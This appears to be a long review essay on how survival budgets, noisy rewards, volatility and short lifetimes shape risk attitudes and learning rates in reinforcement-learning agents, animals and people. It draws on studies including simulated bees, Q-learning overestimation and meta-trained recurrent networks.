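The paper calls an agent risk-seeking if it picks the action with the best average after ignoring all negative outcomes. By that definition, choosing a sure 10 over a sure 1 is both risk-seeking and risk-neutral. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their terms differ from the standard ones. In its final round, the assistant is risk-seeking under both the paper's definition and the standard one, because its certainty equivalent for the extreme answer is 9, while the answer's true average is 4.5. Measured in clipped rewards, however, the assistant is risk-neutral,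 and its objective includes no preference for risk.

These results describe agents that know all the probabilities and act optimally. They don't show that an agent would learn the policy from experience.

### Language models and the two coins

In an appendix, Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models, all since superseded, on the coin game. Each model started with $1 and had to choose a coin for the first of either 3 or 10 rounds. With 10 rounds, all five chose silver, which is correct. With 3 rounds, the three models trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told they could take as much time as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver in both games.

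Gold is a slightly better choice in the short game. The player's expected final wealth is $6.88 after starting with gold and $6.50 after starting with silver, and o3 gave exactly these figures. Finding gold's advantage takes some calculation, which fits the suggestion that models need time to reason before they exploit limited liability.

The evidence is thin, though, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as qualitative. The prompt specified that play would stop if the money ran out, but not whether a player with $1 who lost $10 would owe the other $9. A model that counted the debt had good reason to choose silver. In its working for the 10-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro also counted the $10 loss in full and concluded that silver was best in every round. The same method would have led it to silver in the 3-round game, so the number of rounds alone can't explain why it switched coins. The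 models were also solving a puzzle that stated the rules, so their answers are weak evidence of how training under a survival budget would affect an agent.

### People close to the edge

Studies have found that poor people both avoid gambles and seek them. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) explain this with a desperation threshold, a level of resources that covers a person's basic needs. Just above it, a loss would be a disaster, so people should avoid risk. Below it, they have little more to lose. Someone who is €600 short of their basic needs can meet them by winning €800, but not by accepting a sure €400.

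The study tested this with 472 adults in France and the UK, who answered up to 12 monthly surveys. In each survey, they chose seven times between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure amount, which rose from €100 to €700. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble against the first three amounts and be indifferent at €400. On average, people took it 2.3 times out of 7, so most were risk-averse.

De Courson and colleagues measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs, and the subjective one combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing their home and losing their job. In a model made of two straight lines, risk taking followed the predicted V-shape against subjective resources, falling as resources fell and then rising steeply among the lowest 4% of answers. However, a smooth curve fitted no better than a single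 straight line. Neither model showed a reliable V-shape for objective resources.

The evidence that poor people differ more from one another in risk taking is stronger. Participants preferred the gamble to a sure €500 or more in 12% of the answers from the bottom 5% for subjective resources, compared with 6% of all answers. They refused every gamble in 24% of these answers, compared with 17% overall. Among the objectively poorest, extreme caution was twice as common as in the full sample, but the increase in extreme risk taking was not statistically significant. The variance in risk taking was 37% higher than in the full sample among the objectively poorest and 44% higher among the subjectively poorest. Comparing only averages would hide this variation and could suggest that poverty simply makes people cautious.

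The gambles were hypothetical, however, and the data are correlational. Someone panicking for another reason might report both a desperate situation and a willingness to gamble, which could produce the V-shape without any threshold.

Experimental games can impose a threshold and so come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023) had about 1,000 adults play for points in groups. Players could cooperate, work alone or try to steal, and they lost part of their final payment for every round they spent below a threshold number of points. Falling below the threshold made them more likely to steal, even when stealing lost points on average, and more than doubled the odds of stealing in the first experiment.

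The theory behind the game also predicts that desperate players will ignore the size of the punishment, for much the same reason that a larger penalty fails to deter the AI assistant. But players were somewhat sensitive to it, possibly because they still had something to lose, unlike an agent whose episode is over. A bigger loss left them further from the threshold and so likely to spend more rounds below it.

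If risk taking depends on a person's present resources, it should change when those resources do. De Courson and colleagues cite a study of older Americans in which those who relied most on social security were willing to take more risks shortly before their payments arrived. Houston and Rosenström discuss a 2020 meta-analysis that found a slight link between harsh and unpredictable childhoods and self-reported risk taking, but no link with choices in hypothetical or laboratory tasks. They think these results fit a response to present circumstances better than a strategy fixed in youth.

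### Evidence from trained agents

The clearest example of optimisation producing a switch comes from a board game without a survival budget. Cauwet and Teytaud used evolutionary search to find strategies for a version of Guess Who (*Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games*, 2018). Each player has a secret number between 1 and 128, and the first to identify the other's number wins. The natural approach is to ask questions that halve the remaining candidates.

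In four hours of search against this halving strategy, the best simple strategy found halved its candidates when level or ahead but took risks when behind. With 64 candidates left against an opponent's 8, for example, it would ask about only 4. That question has a 1 in 16 chance of leaving 4 candidates and otherwise leaves 60. Halving would reliably leave 32, which is probably too slow to win. The strategy found by the search won about half its games against the mathematically optimal one.

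Cauwet and Teytaud built the gap between the players into the formula, so the search only had to find which way to use it and how strongly. But the search could have left the gap unused, and it arrived at gambling when behind even though gambling itself was never rewarded. Winning acts as a threshold here, much like the bird's energy requirement at dusk.

Go programs show how an agent can avoid risk once it is above the threshold. According to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), successors of AlphaGo play lower-scoring endgame moves because they trained on a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Such a program has no reason to pursue extra points once it is winning, and it should give some up if that makes the win more secure.

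Studies of learning under actual survival budgets provide less evidence about whether agents learn to switch between avoiding and seeking gambles. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) tests learning algorithms that attach an adjustable penalty to ruin. As the penalty rises, more runs survive all 500 rounds, and the designer can trade survival against the expected final budget. The caution comes from this penalty, so the results don't show that a budget alone would teach an agent to be cautious.

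*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) comes closer to the right conditions. Its agents move through a simulated field and eat objects that raise their satiety by up to 50 points or lower it by up to 25. Satiety also falls steadily, and the episode ends when it reaches zero. Agents that received a reading of their satiety survived longest, and the reading helped them avoid overeating and exhausting the food supply. Some simpler agents had neither this reading nor a memory, so they could not tell how close they were to starving.

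That difference affects risk attitudes because an agent can switch between caution and gambling only if it can observe or infer its budget. An agent that can't would have to learn a single compromise for both rich and poor states, and would probably keep it where ruin was no longer possible. Sokoloski and colleagues did not test how their agents responded to gambles, but they could add two foods with the same average effect on satiety, one steady and one variable, and record which food agents choose when hungry and when well fed.

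## How learning from noisy rewards creates risk attitudes

An agent with no survival budget and no term for risk in its objective can still come to favour or avoid gambles if it has to learn their average payoffs from its own results. Whether it favours or avoids them depends on the learning method and the environment that shaped it.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a problem for any learner that repeats what has worked. If bad luck makes an option look worse than it is, the learner stops trying it and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake, like Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. If good luck makes an option look better than it is, the learner keeps trying it and discovers the mistake. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates.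 The bias mostly affects gambles, because a sure payment is the same every time.

Suppose an agent can choose between a machine that always gives 0 points and one that gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. It starts with the gamble and stays as long as its average reward so far is at least 0. Half of agents lose on the first play and never return. About three quarters have quit within 10 plays, and 92% within 100. Quitting doesn't lower their expected reward here, because both machines average 0. But if the gamble wins 60% of the time, it averages 0.2 points per play, and two thirds of agents still eventually abandon it.

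Most learning programs keep exploring, but this doesn't always prevent risk aversion. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, a standard method that picks the option with the best average so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random. They let ε shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying both machines. They proved that, with the two fair machines above, the probability that the agent picks the sure one approaches 1.

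The proof uses the running total of the gamble's payoffs. While the total is positive, the agent plays the gamble in almost every round, so the total keeps changing and soon falls below zero. While it is negative, it changes only in the rare rounds when the agent explores, so it stays negative for a long time. With a fixed ε of 10%, the agent plays the gamble in 19 of 20 rounds when the total is positive and in 1 of 20 when it is negative. In the long run, it plays the gamble in about 22% of rounds, compared with 50% for an indifferent agent.

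With enough data, the agent's estimate of the gamble's value gets very close to zero, but it is usually slightly below. When the two options are equally good, that small error decides the choice. If the gamble is better, the agent eventually learns this, but in one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations it spent a long time choosing a sure 0 over a gamble that averaged 0.1.

The bias can appear even when a learner only samples a disappointing option less, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a source that averages 0, then draws ten more if the first two look good but only one more if they look bad. Bad first impressions therefore carry more weight in the final average. With a standard deviation of 1, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of learners underestimate the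 source. With a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate is −0.71. The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so noisier rewards should make such a learner more cautious. Even ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, mostly end up below the true average across all options, although a few large overestimates balance this out.

Small changes to the algorithm can remove or reverse the effect, even when the options and the goal stay the same. Haupt and Narayanan restored neutrality by adding a bonus to options that the agent had rarely tried. They also restored it by dividing each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that option, though this result was for two options and required enough exploration. When they divided by the probability itself, which statisticians would consider the proper correction, the agent became risk-seeking.

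### Bees that evolved to learn fast

How fast an agent learns also matters, and learning fast is an advantage in a changing environment. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, simulated bees that foraged among blue and yellow flowers. Each bee made 100 flights. An evolutionary algorithm then bred the next generation mainly from the bees that had collected the most nectar, and repeated this 500 times. Offspring inherited genes that set how they learned, but not what their parents had learned.

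Flowers of one colour always held 0.7 microlitres of nectar, while a fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty. The colours swapped roles once, at a random point in the middle half of each bee's life. Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned. Niv and colleagues then tested these bees on two colours with the same average nectar. Flowers of one colour always held 0.5 microlitres, while half the flowers of the other held 1 microlitre and half were empty. The bees clearly preferred the steady colour.

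The bees might simply have inherited a preference for steady flowers, which had been the richer ones throughout their evolution. To test this, Niv and colleagues evolved new populations with no noise at all. Every flower of one colour held 0.8 microlitres and every flower of the other held 0.3, and the colours still swapped. When these bees first met variable flowers, they also preferred the steady ones.

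The explanation is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome that a learner closes after each experience. The bees evolved rates of about 0.8. A bee that expects 0.5 from the variable colour and finds an empty flower will then expect only 0.1, so it goes to the steady colour and seldom comes back. Niv and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how a bee chooses, any learning rate above zero makes it avoid a variable option that has the same average as a steady one. Higher rates make it more averse. Likewise, with the two machines above, an ε-greedy agent that remembers only the gamble's latest payoff, which amounts to a learning rate of 1, plays the gamble in about 10% of rounds instead of 22%.

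This result goes against the popular life-history prediction. Volatility favours fast learning, and fast learning makes noisy options look bad, so bees from an unpredictable world became more cautious. They were also cautious with flowers unlike any in their evolutionary past, because they still used the same learning rule. Their caution didn't lower their average reward in this test, though, since both colours had the same average.

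The study provides less evidence about noise as a training condition. Niv and colleagues tried to evolve bees in a world where both flower colours gave variable rewards, but none learned to forage better than chance, even after thousands of generations. They suggest that such a world would call for a lower learning rate, which would weaken risk aversion without removing it.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

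So far, the agents have learned equally from good and bad surprises. Now let an agent use a learning rate *a* when a payoff is better than expected and *b* when it is worse. For a gamble that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, a win raises the learned value V by a(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by bV. The value settles, on average, where the two balance:

p × a(1 − V) = (1 − p) × bV

which gives

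V = pa / (pa + b(1 − p))

With equal rates, V is p, the true average. With p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, V is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. This agent would choose the gamble over a sure 0.7, although the gamble pays only 0.5 on average. If the rates are swapped, V is 0.25 and the agent would choose a sure 0.3 over the gamble. In both cases the agent learns the value of sure payments correctly, because they soon stop being surprising.

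For a coin flip between m + d and m − d, the same reasoning gives a learned value of

m + d × (a − b)/(a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the agent overvalues the flip by half of d. More noise therefore makes an optimistic learner more risk-seeking and a pessimistic one more risk-averse. These formulas assume that the agent keeps playing, but a pessimistic learner often stops, so the hot stove effect adds to its caution.

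### Which environments favour optimism

If harsh conditions favour risk taking, biologists might expect them to favour optimistic learning too. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, by Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, uses simulations to test which environments favour optimistic learning. The payout rates given earlier for the poor and rich slot machines come from this study. Each of 1,000 agents had its own learning rates for good and bad surprises, plus three settings that governed how randomly it chose and whether it tended to repeat its choices. After 160 plays on pairs of slot machines, the 5% of agents that had chosen the better machine least often died out, and the top 5% each left two copies. The researchers ran this for 200 generations and repeated the process 100 times for each environment.

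The table gives the average difference between the evolved learning rates. A positive number means agents learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. The reversals in the table came at regular intervals.

| Environment | Rate for good minus rate for bad surprises | Repetitions that evolved optimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (5% and 95% chance of a win) | 0.18 | 100% |
| Medium (25% and 75%) | 0.21 | 100% |
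| Difficult (45% and 55%) | 0.08 | 100% |
| Poor (5% and 55%) | 0.52 | 100% |
| Rich (45% and 95%) | −0.03 | 36% |
| New pair of machines every 80 plays | 0.15 | 100% |
| New pair every 20 plays | 0.27 | 100% |
| New pair every 5 plays | 0.40 | 100% |
| Machines swap once in 160 plays | 0.22 | 100% |
| Machines swap 7 times | 0.17 | 96% |
| Machines swap 31 times | −0.29 | 0% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the medium environment and the one with a new pair every 20 plays gave 0.21 and 0.27 despite having the same settings.

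In line with the life-history prediction, the poorest environment favoured the most optimism, and shorter learning periods favoured more optimism than longer ones. Hoxha and colleagues attribute the effect of poverty to the information carried by rare outcomes, which in a poor environment are wins. Optimism also exaggerates the difference between a good machine and a bad one, which makes it easier to stay with the good one after an unlucky loss.

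Frequent reversals had the opposite effect. With 31 swaps, agents evolved to learn more from bad surprises than from good ones, whether the swaps came at regular or random times. This is probably because a loss on the better machine may mean that the machines have swapped. With 7 swaps, the outcome depended on their timing and ranged from clear optimism to no bias.

Comparing new machines with swapped machines separates the effect of a short learning period from the effect of volatility. In the fastest-changing environment of each type, the machines were replaced or swapped about every five plays, yet new machines favoured strong optimism and swapped machines favoured clear pessimism. With a new pair, the agent presumably starts without expectations and needs to find a good machine quickly. After a swap, its old expectations are exactly wrong and it needs to drop them.

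The support for the life-history prediction is also indirect. Every agent played 160 rounds and none died early, so a short learning period didn't mean a short life. Agents had to tell two noisy machines apart, and they never chose between a gamble and a sure payment. The formula above implies that they would overvalue the gamble if their optimism carried over to such a choice. But average learning rates also rose as the learning period shortened, and fast learning made the bees cautious. That caution comes from overreacting to losses, so optimism would probably outweigh it if the learning rate for bad surprises stayed low, though the study didn't test this.

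### Inflated and deflated values in deep reinforcement learning

Many agents built on neural networks have a further source of bias because they learn from their own estimates. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent estimates the return from each action in each state, and each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, because the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was positive.

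A textbook example by Sutton and Barto shows how this can draw an agent towards noise. From the starting state, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with 0 points, or left, to a state with many actions. Each of these actions ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going right is better on average, but if there are ten actions on the left and the agent has tried each once, its highest estimate averages about 1.4. Without noise, that estimate would be −0.1 and the agent would go right.

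*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran this example and found substantial overestimation. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to pick the best action and another to value it, so an error in one doesn't automatically inflate the other. It did much better, but even after learning had settled, it went left slightly more often than random exploration would explain. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) proved separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates, with the tighter bound on underestimates. Lee cautions that these are upper bounds, so overestimates need not dominate in every run.

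In a small problem, an agent tends to correct its own overestimates, because it chooses the overestimated option and collects more data on it. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect. Overestimation is more persistent in actor-critic methods, where one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. The actor keeps finding and exploiting the critic's latest errors, even in an environment without noise.

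Designers often respond by making the critic pessimistic. In Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, the critic predicts an average μ and a spread σ for the value of each action, and both networks learn from

μ − βσ

where β sets the degree of pessimism. With a β of 0.5, a coin flip between 0 and 10 points counts as 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. For a simple coin flip, this is the same discount as learning three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones. The correction is meant to cancel overestimation, but it also makes the agent averse to noise.

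Özalp demonstrated this side effect in a task where the agent is a point moving across a plane towards a target. At each step, the agent loses 0.1 points plus the remaining distance, which favours short routes. A circular danger zone lies in the way, where each step carries a risk of losing 10 points. The risk is 10% at the centre and lower towards the edge. Özalp designed the task so that a risk-neutral agent should go straight through the zone and a risk-averse one should go around it. Agents with a low β crossed the zone, and agents with a higher β increasingly avoided it. Özalp trained only one agent per setting, so the result illustrates the effect more than it measures it, but the direction matches the formula's prediction.

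No single level of pessimism (β) worked everywhere. Going from no pessimism to a β of 0.5 raised a simulated one-legged robot's score from about 1,130 points to 3,360, but lowered the score for landing a spacecraft in wind and turbulence from 266 to −78. Özalp suggests that pessimism helps when the spread comes mostly from the critic's own errors, and can hold back exploration when the spread comes from the environment. The scores only partly fit this explanation, since two simulated robots without environmental noise also did best with no pessimism.

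A more common form of pessimism trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The critics disagree most about actions they have little data on, so this penalises unfamiliar actions more than noisy ones. Özalp objects that these are the actions an agent should explore. If the agent lowers its estimates of them, it will try them less often and may never collect the data that would show they were better than estimated.

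## What agents meta-learn from short lives and volatile rewards

For the simulated bees in the previous section, researchers chose the general form of the learning rule and evolution tuned its settings. In meta-reinforcement learning, training across many tasks produces the learning rule itself. Training conditions can therefore shape how an agent learns within a task, and even whether it learns at all.

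### Two loops of learning

*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) describes meta-reinforcement learning as two loops. In the inner loop, the agent plays a single task, such as a bandit with particular payout rates. In the outer loop, the training program draws a new task for each episode and adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward in later tasks. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so only the inner loop continues.

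A network with frozen weights can still learn if it is recurrent, which means that its activity at one step feeds into its activity at the next. At each step it receives its last action and the reward that followed, so a loss changes its activity and, through that, its next choice. Suppose the outer loop draws thousands of bandit tasks, each with two slot machines. A network that leaves a machine after several losses earns more than one that ignores its results, so training strengthens the connections that make it leave, without anyone programming that rule.

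Something similar may happen in brains. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers blocked changes to the connections between neurons in part of the frontal cortex of mice. The mice stopped improving from one session to the next, but expert mice could still learn within a session.

A meta-trained agent's lifetime is the number of steps it has in one task before it is reset. What it learns about the task is useful only if it increases the agent's reward within that time.

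### When it pays not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when an agent benefits from learning. Their agent has T pulls to divide between two slot machines. One always pays 0. The other pays random amounts with mean μ and standard deviation σ_l. The mean μ is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, so the second machine is usually worse.

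Each trial of the uncertain machine costs 1 point on average, but it helps to reveal whether the machine is worth playing for the rest of the agent's life. An agent that tries it n times and then stays with whichever machine looks better can expect a total of

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trials. The first term is the cost of exploring. The second is what the agent earns afterwards from the uncertain machine, which it plays only if its estimate is above zero. An agent that never explores gets exactly 0.

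Suppose σ_p and σ_l are both 1. The uncertain machine is then better in 16% of lifetimes. With 100 pulls, the best plan is to try it twice, for an expected total of 2.3 points. With 40 pulls or fewer, no number of trials has a positive expected total, so the agent should take the sure 0 for its whole life, even though it will sometimes miss a better machine.

As payouts become noisier, the ideal agent explores slightly more, because each trial is less informative, and then abruptly stops exploring. If the lifetime stays at 100 pulls and σ_l rises to 1.5, the best number of trials is three, for a gain of only 0.2 points. At a σ_l of 1.6, the best number is zero.

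Lange and Sprekeler then meta-trained recurrent networks on many combinations of σ_p, σ_l and lifetime. The networks' behaviour matched the calculation, including the boundary and how it moved with the lifetime. Where learning was worthwhile, the networks tried the uncertain machine and then settled on the better one. Where it wasn't, they always chose the sure machine, even in a test where the uncertain one was better.

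Near the boundary, the outcome of training depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks just on the side where learning is the better strategy, and the networks differed only in their random starting points. Some never touched the uncertain machine, while others explored it to varying degrees. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy. The split probably occurs because the two strategies yield almost the same reward near the boundary and a compromise between them yields less, so training settles on one or the other.

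The training settings may have contributed too. The discount factor γ started at 0.4 and rose to 0.999 over most of the training. With a γ of 0.4, an agent counts the immediate loss from a trial but gives hardly any weight to benefits that come many pulls later, so some networks may have given up exploring before γ was high enough to make it worthwhile. In any case, two agents trained in the same environment can end up with opposite habits. A researcher who trains one agent in a harsh environment and one in a mild environment could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of harshness.

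### Short lives and small rewards

In Lange and Sprekeler's second experiment, agents could seek rewards that were easy or hard to find. They moved around a six-by-six gridworld with three invisible goals. A small reward was always in the same place. A medium reward could be in any of 5 places and a large one in any of 11, and both stayed put for the agent's lifetime. An agent that reached a goal collected the reward and went back to the start, so it could return to the same goal repeatedly.

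The length of the agents' lifetime in training determined which reward they went for. Agents with short lives walked repeatedly to the small, safe reward. Agents with longer lives first searched for the medium reward and then exploited it, and those with the longest lives also searched for the large one. Lange and Sprekeler illustrate the three strategies with lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps. The designers had set γ to at least 0.99 by the end of training, so the agents' short-sightedness came from their short lifetimes.

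The long-lived agents also became short-sighted towards the end of their lives. When they had too few steps left to reach the goal they had been exploiting, they switched to the small reward nearby. Someone who saw only these last steps might conclude that the agents were impatient by nature.

Lange and Sprekeler tested whether learned behaviour carries over by giving agents a different lifetime from the one they had trained with. Reward per step fell as the difference between the two lifetimes grew, whether the new lifetime was longer or shorter. Agents trained with short lifetimes remained short-sighted when given 100 steps. They kept walking to the small reward, even though they had enough time to find and exploit a better one.

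This result is weaker evidence of a lasting preference. Each agent had trained with only one lifetime length, so it had no reason to learn to recognise a longer lifetime or how to behave in one. Training with varied lifetimes might remove the effect. The weights were also frozen, and an agent that continued to train would presumably adapt. Lange and Sprekeler do, however, point out a practical risk for robots trained in simulation. Engineers often want a robot to adapt quickly to its real body, before it damages itself, so they train it with a short horizon. This favours fixed habits and may leave the robot exploring too little to find the best policy.

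Short lives made these agents short-sighted, as life-history theory predicts, but not risk-seeking. They chose the sure reward over the large, uncertain one, which is the opposite of the youthful recklessness in popular accounts of fast life histories. This isn't risk aversion in the strict sense, because the uncertain slot machine pays less on average than the sure one. Even a risk-neutral agent should avoid it unless it has time to use what it learns, so agents with little time left have less reason to explore. The agents also had fixed lifetimes and couldn't die early or exhaust a budget, so they lacked one reason to gamble identified in earlier sections.

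### What an agent needs in order to explore

An agent trained only to collect reward should still explore when doing so leads to more reward later. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this without giving agents any bonus for trying new things. They proposed three requirements for such exploration: the same task has to recur, the agent has to remember earlier episodes, and training has to give weight to rewards in later episodes.

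The agents, built on a small language model, played either three slot machines or Frozen Lake, a gridworld where they had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of one that already knows the best policy.

| Average number of episodes per task | Score with slot machines | Score in Frozen Lake |
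| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Frequent change therefore removed most of the benefit of learning. But these scores measure exploration only indirectly. With an average of three episodes per task, even an agent that explores perfectly has little time to use what it finds, so its score would fall too. The score of a standard algorithm with a fixed rate of random exploration fell from 0.50 to −0.08 over the same range.

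Memory was also essential. In Frozen Lake, cutting the agent's memory to a quarter of its original size lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.12. With slot machines, where episodes are much shorter, performance collapsed only when memory was cut to about 3%.

The third requirement turned out to be less strict. Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to 0, so training gave no weight to rewards after the current episode. Agents playing slot machines still explored and earned about as much as before. When the network had little evidence, its value estimates varied erratically with the details of its history, so its early choices were close to random. Its choices became more consistent as evidence accumulated. In Frozen Lake, where exploring takes several steps, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

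So a short horizon does not always stop an agent from exploring. One reason may be that these agents trained on recordings of random behaviour, so they saw the results of exploring without having to explore themselves. Lange and Sprekeler's agents learned from their own choices, which exposed them to the hot stove effect.

### Volatility speeds learning up and noise slows it down

The simplest way for an agent to learn from outcomes is the delta rule, in which α is the learning rate:

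new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

If an agent expects 5 points and gets 9, a learning rate of 0.69 raises its expectation to about 7.8, while a rate of 0.33 raises it to about 6.3.

The best learning rate depends on why outcomes vary. In Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, the starting point is a standard formula for tracking a value that drifts at random:

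α = u / (u + s)

Here s is the variance of the noise and u is the agent's uncertainty about the true value just before it sees the outcome. Each outcome reduces the uncertainty to (1 − α)u, and the drift then adds v, the volatility. Once the two effects balance, αu = v, which gives

u = (v + √(v² + 4vs)) / 2

The table shows the resulting learning rates for the values that Piray and Daw used in their simulations.

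| Volatility (v) | Noise (s) | Best learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 |

As with the slot machines in the first section, an agent should give a surprising result more weight in a volatile world and less in a noisy one. If volatility and noise both triple, the best learning rate does not change. We therefore cannot say how an "unpredictable" environment should affect learning without knowing which kind of unpredictability it has.

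The agent also has to work out whether it faces volatility or noise, which is hard because both make outcomes more variable. Under volatility, though, neighbouring outcomes resemble each other because the true value moves gradually, while noise makes each outcome less like the one before. Piray and Daw show that a learner that can't detect noise will mistake it for volatility and learn too fast. They suggest that anxious people may do this, treating bad luck as a sign that the world has changed. An agent that made the same mistake would tend to avoid noisy options, as the fast-learning bees did.

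People can adjust their learning rates in the direction the theory predicts. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had 18 people guess whether blue or green would win. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue won 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour won 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the volatile phase first. People learned faster in the volatile phase, and their average learning rates were close to those of an ideal learner.

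Later results are less consistent. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) used the same design but found no significant difference in trial-by-trial learning rates. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (Lloyd, McKay and Furl, 2025), participants played a game of picking apples from trees that gradually ran out. Their learning rates were lower when conditions were volatile, although simulations showed that higher rates would have earned more. They adapted instead by choosing more randomly, which also helps to reveal changes. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* found that bats had an average learning rate of 0.14 in a volatile environment and 0.22 in a stable one. The formula gives the best learning rate for a particular kind of change,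 and animals and people evidently have other ways of coping.

### When change is too fast to follow

Volatility should speed up learning only up to a point. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, simulated agents that had to predict the value of food from its ingredients. The ingredients' values differed between two environments, and the world switched between them at random. An evolutionary algorithm set the agents' learning rates.

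When switches were rare, the agents evolved slow learning, which gave them accurate and stable predictions. As switches became more frequent, the learning rate rose to a peak, then fell, eventually to zero. Agents in the fastest-changing worlds stopped adapting and always guessed the average of the two environments. Noisier rewards also lowered the learning rate, in some cases to zero.

To see why, suppose an ingredient is worth either +1 or −1, and an agent always expects the last value it saw. Whenever the value switches, the agent is wrong by 2, for a squared error of 4. An agent that always expects 0 has a squared error of 1 every time. If the value switches on more than a quarter of steps, the agent that ignores its experience has the lower average squared error.

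This is compatible with Piray and Daw's formula. In their model, the true value can drift anywhere, so if an agent stopped learning, its estimate would become less and less accurate. In the simulated food world, the values kept returning to the same two sets, so evolution could build their average into the agent from birth. Very frequent change favours a fixed habit only if some habit is tolerable in every state of the world. The result resembles the earlier finding by Fenneman and colleagues that acting without gathering information can be beneficial when change is very frequent.

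Giannakakis and colleagues also evolved agents that moved around and searched for food. These agents' learning rates also fell as the environment changed more often. The agents first had to evolve the ability to move, and they had fewer encounters with food to learn from.

Agents also still learn at intermediate levels of change, but their behavior can look rigid. Tuzsus and colleagues meta-trained recurrent networks on bandits with four options whose payouts drifted over time, and compared 30 copies of the best design with 31 men who had played the same game for 300 rounds. The networks earned about as much as the men but switched options in only 14.5% of rounds, compared with the men's 31.5%. The networks also tended more strongly to repeat earlier choices regardless of the reward.

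The men also favoured options they were uncertain about, which is a way to gain information for later choices, whereas the networks on average slightly avoided such options. The networks tended to stay with an option while its rewards were high and to try others when rewards were low. Training on volatile rewards therefore did not make these networks seek out uncertainty. However, Tuzsus and colleagues had no comparison group of networks trained on stable rewards, so the tendency to stay with an option may come from the training method or the network design rather than from volatility.

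### Learning habits that outlast their environment

An agent that has acquired a way of learning may keep it when conditions change. To test this, Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, had people play a game set in two casinos. In one casino, the better slot machine stayed the same for a whole block. In the other, the better machine switched every 16 to 24 plays. Participants moved between the casinos at random from one play to the next, so they couldn't simply react to a recent run of surprises. They still learned faster in the volatile casino.

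In the last of the three experiments, with 129 people, the researchers then made the two casinos equally volatile without telling anyone. A small part of the old difference in learning rates remained. People had carried over a learning rule rather than a preference, which was sensible because the casinos looked the same as before.

The 2026 experiments by Simoens and colleagues show that people can store such settings and recall them on arrival. In the first experiment, participants tried to catch crabs by lowering a cage into the sea at six places around an island. At some places, the crabs appeared close to a spot that stayed fixed during each visit, so one sighting was very informative. At others, they were widely scattered around it. The first sighting of a visit looked the same everywhere on average, so participants could not use it to tell which kind of place they were at. They still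 moved the cage further after the first sighting at the informative places, a difference that could only have come from earlier visits. An artificial agent could similarly learn quickly in surroundings it recognises as volatile and slowly in others. Whether a habit from training does harm elsewhere may therefore depend on whether the agent can tell the two environments apart.

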